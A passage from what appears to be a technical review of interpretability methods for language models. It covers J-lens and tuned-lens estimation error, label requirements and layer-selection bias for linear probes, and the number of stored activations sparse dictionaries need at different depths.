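Ostrow and colleagues measured coherence on held-out text in four open models and found that it was highest for the leading directions of the J-lens and fell steadily down the ranking. The leading directions also have the largest effect on the output of $J$, so they contribute most to a typical readout. This fits the early success of small samples and suggests that weak or context-dependent concepts would benefit most from a larger corpus.

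Lower coherence could also explain why early layers are noisier. A nudge at layer 4 passes through 16 more layers than one at layer 20, and each can respond differently to different prompts. In the bound above, a fall in coherence from 0.7 to 0.24 quadruples the noise coefficient. Measuring coherence at every layer would test this explanation.

### Averages of heavy-tailed derivatives

Gurnee and colleagues found that Jacobians from individual samples are sometimes heavy-tailed enough for the method of averaging to matter, because rare large values can dominate the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) summed the squared size of the Jacobian over all pairs of source and target positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small fraction of the pairs accounted for most of the total. The typical Jacobian was larger at early layers, but the total was more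 concentrated in a few pairs at late layers.

Suppose one entry of the Jacobian is 1 in 99% of prompts and 101 in the remaining 1%, so its true average is 2. A sample of 10 prompts has a 90% chance of containing only ordinary prompts, in which case the estimate is 1 with no variation between prompts. The researcher would conclude that the entry had converged, although the estimate is half the true average. Even with 100 prompts, there is a 37% chance of missing the rare ones. With 1,000, the standard error is still 0.31, or 16% of the average.

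The $1/\sqrt n$ law holds in this example because the variance is finite, but a small sample usually underestimates the noise. If the variance were infinite, the average would converge more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. The GPT-2-medium curves show no sign of this slower convergence up to 100 prompts.

One remedy is an estimator that resists extreme values, such as the median. The median converges quickly, but to a different quantity from the mean. In the example, it is 1 at every sample size. Gurnee and colleagues tried five recipes for the J-lens on Sonnet 4.5, each with the mean and the median, and the scores were fairly consistent. The recipe that used the mean and stopped at the second-to-last layer was slightly better at recovering intermediate concepts.

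Yan and colleagues tried the opposite fix, keeping only the largest Jacobians. They fitted every version on the same 200 examples and counted how often known intermediate concepts appeared among the top ten tokens across layers and positions.

| Position pairs kept | Average concept score |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 50% | 18.6 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |

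Keeping a fifth of the pairs raised the average score by 18% without new text, though the score on two-step factual questions fell slightly. The large Jacobians therefore seem to carry much of the useful signal, and discarding them as outliers could do harm. Filtering also changes what the lens estimates, so the improvement does not show that the original average used too few prompts.

### Errors that more prompts cannot remove

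More prompts bring the matrix closer to the average derivative over the chosen corpus. That average may still be a poor description of what the later layers do. Let $M$ be the linear map that we would ideally like to have at a layer. With independent prompts, the expected squared error of the fitted lens has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert J_n - M\rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \lVert J-M\rVert^2.$$

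The first part is sampling noise, and the second is bias, which stays the same as $n$ grows. In an invented example with a relative noise coefficient of 4 and a relative bias of 0.3, the total error is 50% after 100 prompts, 33% after 1,000 and 30% after 10,000, so the last 9,000 prompts barely reduce it.

Yan and colleagues take $M$ to be the linear map that best predicts the average of the current and later final activations from the present one, in the sense of least squares. They connect it to the J-lens through Stein's lemma, a result from statistics. Let $f$ be the function that the later layers compute. If activations $h$ follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average derivative $J$ satisfies

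$$J = C_{fh}\,C_{hh}^{-1}.$$

Here $C_{fh}$ is the covariance matrix between the outputs of $f$ and the activations, and $C_{hh}$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The right side is the least-squares slope, so for Gaussian activations the J-lens and the best linear predictor have the same matrix.

A one-dimensional example shows how far the average derivative and the least-squares slope can differ when $h$ is not Gaussian. Let $f$ be a steep step that rises from $-1$ to $1$ near zero. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, both quantities are about 0.80. If instead $h$ is always close to either $-1$ or $1$, the least-squares slope is 1, but the average derivative is 0 regardless of sample size, because $f$ is flat wherever there is data.

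For other distributions, Yan and colleagues derive the exact gap between the two matrices. The gap depends on how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian and on how those departures vary with the output. A separate error arises because no linear map can reproduce a curved function. In Qwen3-8B, both errors and the measured error of the lens were larger at layers further from the output. On this account, the early layers have the most bias as well as the most noise.

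Ostrow and colleagues object to this explanation of the J-lens because transformer activations are far from Gaussian, and a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the lemma's assumptions do not hold exactly. The explanation allows for departures from the Gaussian case, so the disagreement is about how large the correction is and whether the least-squares map is a useful way to think about the J-lens when the correction is large.

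They also object that, whatever the distribution of activations, an average of matrices need not resemble any of the matrices in it. For example, a quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right each preserve a vector's length, but their average is the zero matrix. In the four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, looked unlike those of individual Jacobians. A context-dependent computation can therefore be absent from the lens even if the model performs it on every prompt.

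A further difficulty, identified in *How to track your tangent space* (2026), is that a Jacobian describes nudges in every direction, including directions in which real activations never vary. The paper proposes projecting each nudge onto directions that stay within the set of real activations before averaging. This changes the quantity being estimated but not the number of prompts.

*R-lens* (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that early readouts suffer from more than sampling noise. The R-lens is fitted like a J-lens, but with a backward pass altered to stop errors from building up over many layers, for instance by treating normalisation scaling factors as constants. On a prompt about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens first showed it at layer 14. On nearly all the models, deleting R-lens directions also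 reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than deleting J-lens directions did. The advantage grew with model size and was absent in the smallest models.

In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token at all 11 layers tested, across 60 held-out prompts. The raw J-lens also did worse on GPT-2-medium, but adding a multiple of the identity matrix to $J_\ell$ improved it at every layer without any new text. At layer 12, the adjusted lens scored 0.294 and the logit lens 0.275. These results are weak evidence about the J-lens's overall usefulness because it is not designed to predict the next token.

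### The language of the fitting text

Changing the corpus can change a lens much more than resampling within the same corpus. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted J-lenses to the same model on texts in different languages and applied them to identical activations. On a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the lens fitted on English text gave "London", while the one fitted on Chinese text gave the city's Chinese name.

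For Ministral-3-8B, they also fitted two lenses per language on separate sets of 100 texts, which shows how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which two lenses chose different top tokens, out of 90 prompts for English and German and 80 for every other comparison. The four layers are 22, 26, 28 and 31 in Ministral and 21, 24, 26 and 29 in Qwen3.5-9B.

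| Lenses compared | Texts per lens | Earliest | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese | 100 | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral, two English fits | 100 | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral, two Chinese fits | 100 | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 100 | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 300 | 79% | 61% | 54% | 64% |
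| Qwen, English and German | 100 | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
| Qwen, English and German | 300 | 87% | 78% | 51% | 27% |

Refits within a language agreed on at least 90% of prompts, so 100 texts were enough to make the top token fairly stable at these layers. The refits disagreed most at the earliest layer tested, which matches the direction of the GPT-2-medium result. But the differences are only a few prompts out of 80, and none of the tested layers is near the start of the network.

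Tripling the number of texts hardly changed the disagreement between languages, as we would expect if the lenses were converging to two different averages. Each extra English text improves the estimate of the English average but doesn't bring it closer to the Chinese one. With 100 texts per lens, the dominant script across layers was Latin for the English fit and Chinese for the Chinese fit on 39 of the 80 Qwen prompts. This split did become less frequent with 300 texts.

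At layer 26 of Qwen, the English and Chinese lenses chose different tokens on 51% of prompts, but the same underlying feature contributed most to both lenses' top choices on 75%. The corpus may therefore affect which word the lens shows for a concept more than which concept it shows. This makes the choice of corpus matter a great deal when using the lens to study which language a model "thinks" in.

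A researcher who plans to read activations from several languages should probably include some prompts in each language before adding more in any one. Sampling theory can also help here, with each language treated as a stratum and weighted by how often the lens will be used on it. He et al. needed about 11 GPU-hours to fit one Qwen lens on 100 prompts, so on that hardware the choice between more text and more varied text has a noticeable effect on compute.

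### How much early layers should count

The noisiest layers are also the hardest to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues describe J-lens readouts in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5 as noisy and largely uninterpretable, even with 1,000 sequences. In these layers, the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens almost never agree on the top token.

This weakens the case for collecting more prompts to help early layers. If the long-run average at layer 4 gives uninformative readouts, estimating it more precisely has little value, and the layer deserves a low weight however noisy it is. In the earlier two-layer example, which used the same fourfold ratio, some backward passes should stop before reaching layer 4 once that layer's weight falls below about 0.22 times that of layer 20.

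The R-lens results are a reason not to set the weight to zero, because they suggest that early layers contain readable concepts and that the standard J-lens misses some of them. To find those concepts, changing the backward pass is a better first step than fitting the J-lens on more text. The change might also affect how many prompts the early layers need, since it removes some of the terms that make gradients erratic, but checking this would require measuring the R-lens's noise by layer.

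### Tuned lenses

There is much less evidence about how quickly tuned lenses converge. Belrose and colleagues trained the translator at every layer on 65.5 million tokens, about 500 times as much text as the default J-lens uses. Nobody appears to have published how a tuned lens's error at each layer changes with the number of training tokens, so we cannot tell whether that amount was too small for some layers or far too large for others.

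The comparison by Gurnee and colleagues provides indirect evidence about convergence at different depths. The tuned lens predicted the model's output better than the other lenses did at every depth, as its training objective would suggest. In the first third of the network, though, its matrix was effectively the identity, and its whole advantage over the logit lens came from the offset, which is the same for every activation. When they removed the offset, the KL divergence between the two lenses' readouts fell to nearly zero.

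An offset has thousands of times fewer parameters than a matrix, so it is much easier to estimate. If an early translator can usefully learn only the offset, early layers should need the *least* data for a tuned lens, the reverse of the J-lens. The final divergence at those layers could still be the highest because of the floor.

An early matrix could also be near the identity because it received too little training, since training starts with the matrix set to the identity. Doubling the training tokens at a few early layers would separate the two cases. If the matrix stays near the identity and the held-out divergence does not fall, those layers already had enough data. If the matrix moves away from the identity and the divergence falls, the equal schedule stopped too soon.

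Changing the corpus also affects ridge translators, a relative of the tuned lens that fits its matrix by penalised least squares. He and colleagues fitted English and Chinese versions for Qwen on 100 texts each, and the two versions chose different top tokens on 91%, 94%, 78% and 24% of prompts at the four layers. Without refits in the same language, it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the language and how much from estimating a large matrix on so little text. The sharp drop at the last layer is consistent with either explanation, since a translator near the output has less to learn.

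## How much labelled data do probes need at each depth?

The number of labels a linear probe needs at a layer depends on how far apart the two classes of activations are relative to the spread within each class. For the simplest kind of probe, we can calculate this number directly.

### The difference-of-means probe

The difference-of-means probe subtracts one class's average activation from the other's. Let $\delta_\ell$ be the true difference at layer $\ell$, and let $\Sigma_\ell$ be the covariance matrix within each class, which we assume is the same for both. The trace of $\Sigma_\ell$ is the average squared distance between an activation and its class mean. With $n$ independent labelled examples, half in each class, each estimated mean has an expected squared error of $2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\ell)/n$. The two errors add, so the estimate $u_\ell$ satisfies

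$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert u_\ell-\delta_\ell\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert^2} = \frac{r_\ell}{n}, \qquad r_\ell = \frac{4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\ell)}{\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert^2}.$$

The relative error is therefore $\sqrt{r_\ell}/\sqrt n$, which makes $\sqrt{r_\ell}$ the layer's noise coefficient. This coefficient stays the same if we multiply every activation at the layer by a constant, so we can compare layers without rescaling them.

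The distance between class means, relative to the spread within each class, can change a great deal with depth. If a model computes a property in its middle layers, the class means will be close together in the early layers and move apart later. They may move closer again, relative to the spread, as the last layers predict the next token. Halving this relative distance quadruples the number of labels needed for the same relative error.

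A probe's user cares about classification more than about the error in $u_\ell$. For classes with Gaussian distributions, the AUROC is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\delta_\ell\rVert^2}{\sqrt{2\left(\delta_\ell^{\top}\Sigma_\ell\,\delta_\ell + 4\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\ell^2)/n\right)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term under the root comes from variation along the line between the class means, and more labels do not reduce it. The second comes from errors in the estimated direction and shrinks as $1/n$. We derived this approximation for the present purpose, but published theories of learning from few examples have the same structure. In *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025), a study of image-processing networks, the error depends on the distance between class centres relative to their spread, on the number of dimensions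 the spread covers, and on its overlap with the line between the centres. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) adds that the effect of dimension disappears with enough training samples, while the overlap causes an error that never does.

If the variance is the same in every direction, the two terms are equal when $n=r_\ell$. The table applies the formula to two invented layers with 4,096 coordinates each. The class means are two standard deviations apart at the first layer, which gives $r_\ell = 4{,}096$, and one apart at the second, which gives $r_\ell = 16{,}384$.

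| Labels | AUROC, means 2 apart | AUROC, means 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Unlimited | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The second layer is noisier and has a lower ceiling. Neyman allocation, applied to the relative error, would give it twice as many labels as the first layer, even though it can never match what the first achieves with 10,000 labels. At a layer where the property is absent, $\delta_\ell$ is zero and $r_\ell$ is infinite, so almost all the labels would go to a probe that cannot work.

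### Whitening and regularisation

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a few very large coordinates can dominate the trace. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the activations so that every direction has the same variance. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes the resulting probe, which uses the direction $\Sigma_\ell^{-1}\delta_\ell$ and is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis.

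Suppose a layer has 100 coordinates. One has variance 900 and carries no information about the label. The other 99 have variance 1, and the class means differ by 2 in one of them. The trace and $r_\ell$ are both 999. Whitening reduces both to 100, so reaching the same relative error takes about a tenth as many labels. A few irrelevant coordinates can therefore make a layer look noisy, and whitening may change which layers seem to need the most data.

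This calculation assumes we know $\Sigma_\ell$. With 4,096 coordinates, $\Sigma_\ell$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from fewer labelled examples than coordinates has no inverse. Unlabelled activations can help if they come from the same balanced mixture of classes. Their covariance is $\Sigma_\ell+\delta_\ell\delta_\ell^{\top}/4$, and using its inverse in place of $\Sigma_\ell^{-1}$ gives a probe with the same direction. We then need labels only to estimate $\delta_\ell$.

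Replacing $\Sigma_\ell$ with $\Sigma_\ell+\lambda I$ gives a regularised probe between these two, close to full whitening when $\lambda$ is small and close to the plain difference of means when $\lambda$ is large. A larger $\lambda$ makes the direction vary less from sample to sample but adds a bias that more labels do not remove if $\lambda$ stays fixed. The best $\lambda$ depends on the layer and the number of labels, so using the same value at every layer can favour some depths over others.

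The fitting method can matter just as much. In *Hypernym Bias* (2025), a study of image classifiers, probes fitted on ten examples per class did much worse at early layers with a closed-form solution than with iterative training. When a probe fitted on few labels scores poorly at an early layer, the fitting method may therefore be part of the reason.

### Learning curves

Few studies vary both the layer and the number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) covers the widest range of label counts, from 32 to a million, and includes 20 base models. One of its probes reads the last token at a single layer, chosen separately for each training run from five depths (eight for Gemma-4 models). That probe's learning curves therefore describe the chosen layer and cannot show how many labels a fixed early layer would need.

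Error here is one minus AUROC, and the fitted curves start at chance and fall towards a floor. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, a probe on the smallest Qwen2.5 model needed 1,788 labels to get halfway to its floor, while a probe on the largest needed 15. The smallest model's activations have 896 coordinates and the largest model's have 8,192. Extra coordinates alone would make a probe harder to fit, so the larger models probably separate the classes better or concentrate their variation in fewer directions.

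With many labels, the removable error for these Qwen2.5 models falls roughly as $n^{-0.61}$, more slowly than the $1/n$ rate on which Neyman allocation is based. If the error at each fixed layer fell with this same exponent, the allocation that minimizes the summed error would be somewhat more unequal than Neyman's.

Wu and Wei also tested every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models, but at only one dataset size, 100,000 labels. The first layer was near chance, with errors of 0.40 to 0.48. The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network, and its error was 0.018 to 0.085 lower than the last layer's. Since 100,000 labels are far more than the chosen layers needed to get halfway, the first layer's poor results probably reflect a high error floor. Confirming this would require a learning curve at that layer.

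Other recent curves cover only one depth. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 datasets with 20 training sizes from 2 to 1,024, all at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They chose that layer because ordinary probes did best there with plenty of data, but another layer might be better with ten labels. They also tried probes trained on sparse dictionary features instead of raw activations. Adding these to the available methods did not meaningfully improve results at any training size, so the dictionaries did not reduce the need for labels.

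Tyagi and Heimersheim used 1 to 150 positive examples, again with one layer per model, and called comparing layers important future work. Adding many negative examples helped when positives were rare. With 1 to 10 positives, this raised AUROC across the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on honesty detection. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were at most 0.007.

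The difference-of-means calculation helps explain the benefit of extra negatives. With $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the squared error is $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\ell)(1/n_+ + 1/n_-)$. Going from 5 of each to 5 positives and 1,750 negatives roughly halves the error, about as much as doubling both classes would. Further negatives barely help, because the error in the positive mean remains.

### Scoring a layer by the data it needs

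Two papers from 2020 propose judging a layer by how easily a probe learns from it, instead of by accuracy alone. Both test ELMo on labelling words by part of speech. ELMo is an older language model with a layer of word representations (layer 0) and two layers that take context into account.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, both sides train the same probe on all the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next block. Let $Y_j$ be the labels in block $j$ of $S$, and $H_j$ the matching activations. If each label has $K$ possible values and the first block holds $m$ labels, the total is

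$$m\log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j(Y_j\mid H_j)},$$

where $q_j(Y_j\mid H_j)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the correct labels in block $j$. This description length is closely related to the area under the learning curve, so a layer gets a short code if its probe does well early.

Probe accuracy was nearly the same for the two contextual layers, at 97.5% for layer 1 and 97.3% for layer 2, but their description lengths were 96 and 115 kilobits. Changing only the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking but left a clear gap between the description lengths. In a wider set of seven language tasks, layer 1 had the shorter description length on five. On the other two, layer 2 had a slightly shorter description length and higher accuracy.

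Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that description length depends on how many labels are available. By this measure, ELMo's layer 0 ranks first with 461 labels but last with 474,838. They propose instead fixing a target loss $\varepsilon$ and finding the smallest number of labels needed to reach it, which they call the $\varepsilon$ sample complexity.

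| ELMo layer | Loss with 461 labels | Loss with 474,838 labels | Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.17 | More than 474,838 |
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 237,967 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 474,838 |

This is one of the few direct measurements of how many labels different layers need. The apparent twofold difference between layers 1 and 2 is rough because the probes were trained at widely spaced dataset sizes.

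Sample complexity is easy to interpret, but it mixes noise with the floor. If the loss follows the earlier curve $F_\ell+B_\ell n^{-\beta}$, the number of labels needed is

$$n_\varepsilon = \left(\frac{B_\ell}{\varepsilon-F_\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If two layers both have $B_\ell=10$ and $\beta=1$ but their loss floors are 0.05 and 0.09, the first needs 200 labels to reach a loss of 0.1 and the second needs 1,000. An equal split of the data still minimises their summed loss, because an extra label reduces the loss equally at both layers when they have the same number of labels. Researchers therefore need $B_\ell$ and $\beta$ to divide data between layers, but can use the sample complexity directly to pick a layer.

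### Choosing one layer

Picking a layer is more common than dividing labels among layers, because probes at every layer can use the same labels and dividing them gains little. A project that will run its monitor at one layer needs the layer with the best probe, rather than the lowest summed error or the best worst-layer error.

Researchers usually fit a probe at every layer on the same labels and compare the results. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looks for signs that a model can tell when it is being tested. It fitted difference-of-means probes at all 80 layers of a model on each of six datasets, then used AUROC on another dataset to pick the best probe for each training dataset. *Inside-Out* (2025), which studies facts that models know but do not state, trained a probe at each layer and chose one using a development set. Halving the training set from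 2,000 questions to 1,000 barely changed performance, so some of those labels could have been used to choose the layer more reliably.

Suppose we score each layer's probe on 200 validation examples and the accuracies are around 0.85. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.85\times0.15}{200}} \approx 0.025.$$

If one layer scores 0.86 and another 0.84, each on its own 200 examples, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.036. The gap is only 0.02, so it is very weak evidence that the layers differ.

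Scoring both layers on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, because examples that both probes get right or both get wrong cancel out. If only the first probe is right on a share $a$ of the examples and only the second on a share $b$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(a-b)^2}{n}}.$$

With $a=0.04$ and $b=0.02$, the paired standard error is 0.017, half the unpaired value. The gap still comes from only 12 examples, of which the first probe got eight right and the second got the other four. Two equally good probes would produce a split at least this uneven about 39% of the time. For a gap of 0.02 to be twice its standard error, we would need about 600 shared examples, or about 2,500 separate ones for each layer.

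Retraining adds further noise, since a new sample of labels gives a different probe. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) trained probes to predict which of 23 misconceptions a wrong answer reflects. The standard deviation across cross-validation folds reached 0.09, with about three test examples per class in each fold. The researchers therefore compared conditions only qualitatively.

### The winning score is too high

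Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favours layers that were lucky on the validation set. If $L$ layers are equally good, their scores have standard error $s$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the winning score will on average be too high by

$$s\,m_L\sqrt{1-\rho},$$

where $m_L$ is the expected maximum of $L$ independent standard normal variables. For 24 layers, $m_L$ is about 1.95. With $s=0.025$ and independent errors, the bias is 0.049, so the best of 24 layers with a true accuracy of 0.85 would typically score about 0.90. If the layers share validation examples and the correlation is 0.8, the bias falls to 0.022.

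*Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small, noise is high and the options are nearly tied. Neighbouring layers often perform almost equally well, so the choice between them has little effect on the monitor's real performance, but the reported accuracy can still be several points too high. Some corrections for the bias make the estimate too low in the same conditions.

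The measured bias from choosing a layer on the test data varies widely. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared this with choosing the layer on validation data, for models of brain recordings. Over 36 combinations of model and benchmark, choosing on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine combinations, a middle layer chosen on the test data seemed to beat the model's final output, but one chosen on validation data was worse than the final output by more than 0.01. A real advantage remained in 11 combinations.

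*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models represent spelling, found a smaller bias. It tested 12 layers in each of 16 models, with 800 examples per task. The highest score across layers was 0.001 to 0.019 above the score from choosing the layer on separate folds. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) also reports no inflation, but its check involved choosing the number of dimensions a probe used, so it is weak evidence about choosing layers.

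The simplest remedy is to keep a final test set that isn't used to choose the layer. When labels are too scarce for that, nested cross-validation makes better use of them. An inner loop chooses the layer using part of the data, an outer loop scores that choice on the rest, and both repeat with different splits. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains that the outer score evaluates the whole procedure, including the selection. With 32 layers, five outer folds and three inner ones, this takes 480 inner fits, which is practical for linear probes on stored activations. Nested cross-validation matters most for small projects, since the experiments cited in *RobustModelMaker* (2026) found the worst inflation with sample sizes in the low hundreds.

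### Eliminating layers and avoiding the choice

Successive halving gives more data to the layers that are hardest to separate. It tests every layer on a small sample, drops the worse half, and repeats with more data for each remaining layer. For example, it could split a budget of 32,000 evaluations over 32 layers into five rounds of 6,400. Each layer gets 200 in the first round, the remaining 16 get 400 each in the second, and the last two get 3,200 each in the fifth. Those two layers receive 6,200 evaluations each in total, whereas an equal split would give every layer 1,000.

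This division makes sense when each evaluation at a layer needs its own computation, such as a separate run of the model with that layer's activations altered. It does not suit ordinary probes when labels are the main expense. The finalists would need 6,200 distinct labelled prompts, and testing every layer on those same prompts would take little extra computation. With only 1,000 labelled prompts, elimination would save some computation but could not give the finalists more labels.

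Early elimination can also remove a good layer. In the ELMo results, layer 2 had the highest loss with 461 labels but was nearly as good as layer 1 with the full dataset. Dropping layers is safer if their learning curves do not cross, but a researcher cannot tell from the first round whether they will.

Another option is to fix the layer in advance. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) finds that one fixed readout point, 60% of the way through a language model, recovers much of the gain from searching over layers and the components within them. A fixed depth removes the selection bias but may not suit every property. Acharya and colleagues found that about 70% of the information about a word's letters carried by its own tokens was already in the initial token embeddings. When a prompt asked about the letters, the additional signal that grew with model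 size appeared only in late layers.

Wu and Wei tested a probe that reads all the layers together and scores every token. With 32 labels, its AUROC on the largest Qwen2.5 model was 0.28 below that of the single-layer probe. The all-layer probe moved ahead at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones. With a few hundred labels, using a single layer worked better on this task, though some of the difference may come from the all-layer probe reading more tokens.

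## How many activations does a sparse dictionary need at each depth?

Storage matters most for sparse dictionaries, and researchers can save it by training on the same activations many times. How much storage each layer needs depends on how well this reuse works, which may vary with depth.

### Replaying stored activations

Koriagin and colleagues measured how many distinct activations a dictionary needs when the total amount of training is fixed. They trained dictionaries of four widths at layer 15 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active directions per token. Each run used 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. For each total, they tried eight buffer sizes, from 1/128 of the total, replayed 128 times, to the full total, used once. The 96 runs covered every combination of width, total and buffer size.

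Explained variance (EV) rose quickly as the buffer grew and then levelled off. With 128 million presentations and a width of 16k, one million activations used 128 times each gave an EV of 0.580, while 128 million used once each gave 0.639. The table shows the smallest buffer with an EV within 0.005 of the best in its series, which Koriagin and colleagues count as large enough.

| Width | 128M presentations | 640M presentations | 1.28B presentations | Best EV at 1.28B |
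|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 8M | 20M | 20M | 0.653 |
| 32k | 16M | 40M | 40M | 0.681 |
| 64k | 16M | 80M | 80M | 0.703 |
| 128k | 16M | 80M | 160M | 0.720 |

With the longest training, the required buffer grows in proportion to width, at roughly 1,200 unique activations per direction. Because the tested sizes double at each step, the true thresholds could be as low as just over half the numbers shown.

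Replay cannot supply features that the buffer lacks. If activations were independent, a feature that occurs with probability $p$ would be missing from a buffer of $U$ activations with probability $(1-p)^U$. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens would be missing from about 14% of buffers with 20 million activations, but from almost none with 160 million. Tokens from the same text are correlated, so real buffers contain fewer distinct features than this estimate suggests. Wider dictionaries have room for rarer features, which may be why they need larger buffers.

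The thresholds also depend on the tolerance and the type of text. At 640 million presentations, the 32k dictionary needed 80 million unique activations for a tolerance of 0.0025, 40 million for 0.005 and 20 million for 0.01. With the same settings and a tolerance of 0.005, Python code needed 40 million, like the web text in the main experiment, and mathematical text needed 80 million. Koriagin and colleagues trained each dictionary only once, so we don't know how much these thresholds would vary between random seeds.

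### The fitted law

To compare fresh and repeated activations, Koriagin and colleagues convert both into an effective count. If a buffer of $U$ unique activations supplies $N$ presentations, each activation is repeated $R = N/U - 1$ times after its first use. The effective count is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right].$$

The formula assumes that the value of each further repeat decays exponentially, at a rate set by the constant $R^*$. When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, repeats are almost as good as new data and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is close to $N$. When $R$ is much larger, $N_{\text{eff}}$ levels off at $U(1+R^*)$.

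For a dictionary of width $D$, the fitted law is

$$\mathrm{EV} = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}, \qquad R^* = 103.3\,D^{-0.526}.$$

The paper gives no units for these constants. We infer that $D$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions, because the law then reproduces the measurements. For the 16k dictionary trained for 128 passes over one million activations, it gives 0.580, matching the measured value. If $D$ were a plain count, the width term would be at most about 0.003, far too small to explain the 0.067 difference between the best EVs of the narrowest and widest dictionaries.

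As an example, take a 32k dictionary trained on 40 million activations 16 times each, for 640 million presentations. Then $R = 15$ and $R^* = 103.3\times32^{-0.526}\approx16.7$, so

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 40\left[1+16.7\left(1-e^{-15/16.7}\right)\right] \approx 436,$$

$$\mathrm{EV} \approx 0.760 - 0.061 - 0.024 = 0.675.$$

The replayed buffer is equivalent to about 436 million fresh activations. With 640 million fresh activations, the law predicts an EV of 0.679, and the best measured value was 0.680. Using the replayed buffer instead cuts storage sixteenfold and lowers the predicted EV by only about 0.004.

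A stored activation never contributes more than $1+R^*$ fresh ones would, no matter how long training runs. With the fitted constants, this limit is about 25 for a 16k dictionary and 9 for a 128k one, so replay substitutes less well for storing more activations when the dictionary is wide.

The law is accurate enough for choosing a rough buffer size. Its typical error is 0.0048, almost as large as the tolerance used to define a sufficient buffer. It gives the same buffer size as the measurements for six of the twelve combinations of width and training length, and twice that size for the other six.

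### The same curve at three depths

Koriagin and colleagues repeated the experiment at layers 5 and 25, using a width of 32k and 1.28 billion presentations. The best EV was highest at layer 5 (0.713), followed by layer 25 (0.697) and layer 15 (0.681). At all three layers, EV rose with buffer size and then levelled off. The team kept the original law's exponents and repetition constant, and refitted only its level parameters for each layer. The refitted curves had typical errors of at most 0.0009.

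This is good evidence that one exponent can describe early, middle and late layers of this model, but the layers may still need different amounts of data. The refitted parameters include the 0.440 in front of $N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}$, which is the constant $B$ in the earlier allocation formula. Two layers can have curves of the same shape but different values of $B$, and the layer with the larger $B$ needs more data.

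Under the law, at a width of 32k and 1.28 billion presentations, the predicted EV comes within 0.005 of the fresh-data value once the buffer reaches about 49 million activations. If $B$ were twice as large, the buffer would need about 91 million. Koriagin and colleagues publish neither $B$ nor the sufficient buffer size for layers 5 and 25, so their results are compatible with differences of this size between layers. They also tested only one width at these layers, so the buffer size that a wider dictionary needs could vary with depth.

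An older result suggests that early layers do need more training. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries throughout GPT-2 small and found that the number of tokens needed for convergence was "noticeably higher for earlier layers". They give no figures, and their token count is closer to a count of presentations than of unique activations. The best learning rate also varied by up to a factor of two between layers and locations. Learning rate affects how many tokens convergence takes, so tuning could account for part of the difference.

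Gao and colleagues found that early layers had the lowest reconstruction error but took the longest to converge. Giving more data to the layers with the highest error would therefore have favoured the wrong layers in this model, at least for convergence.

### Dividing storage between layers

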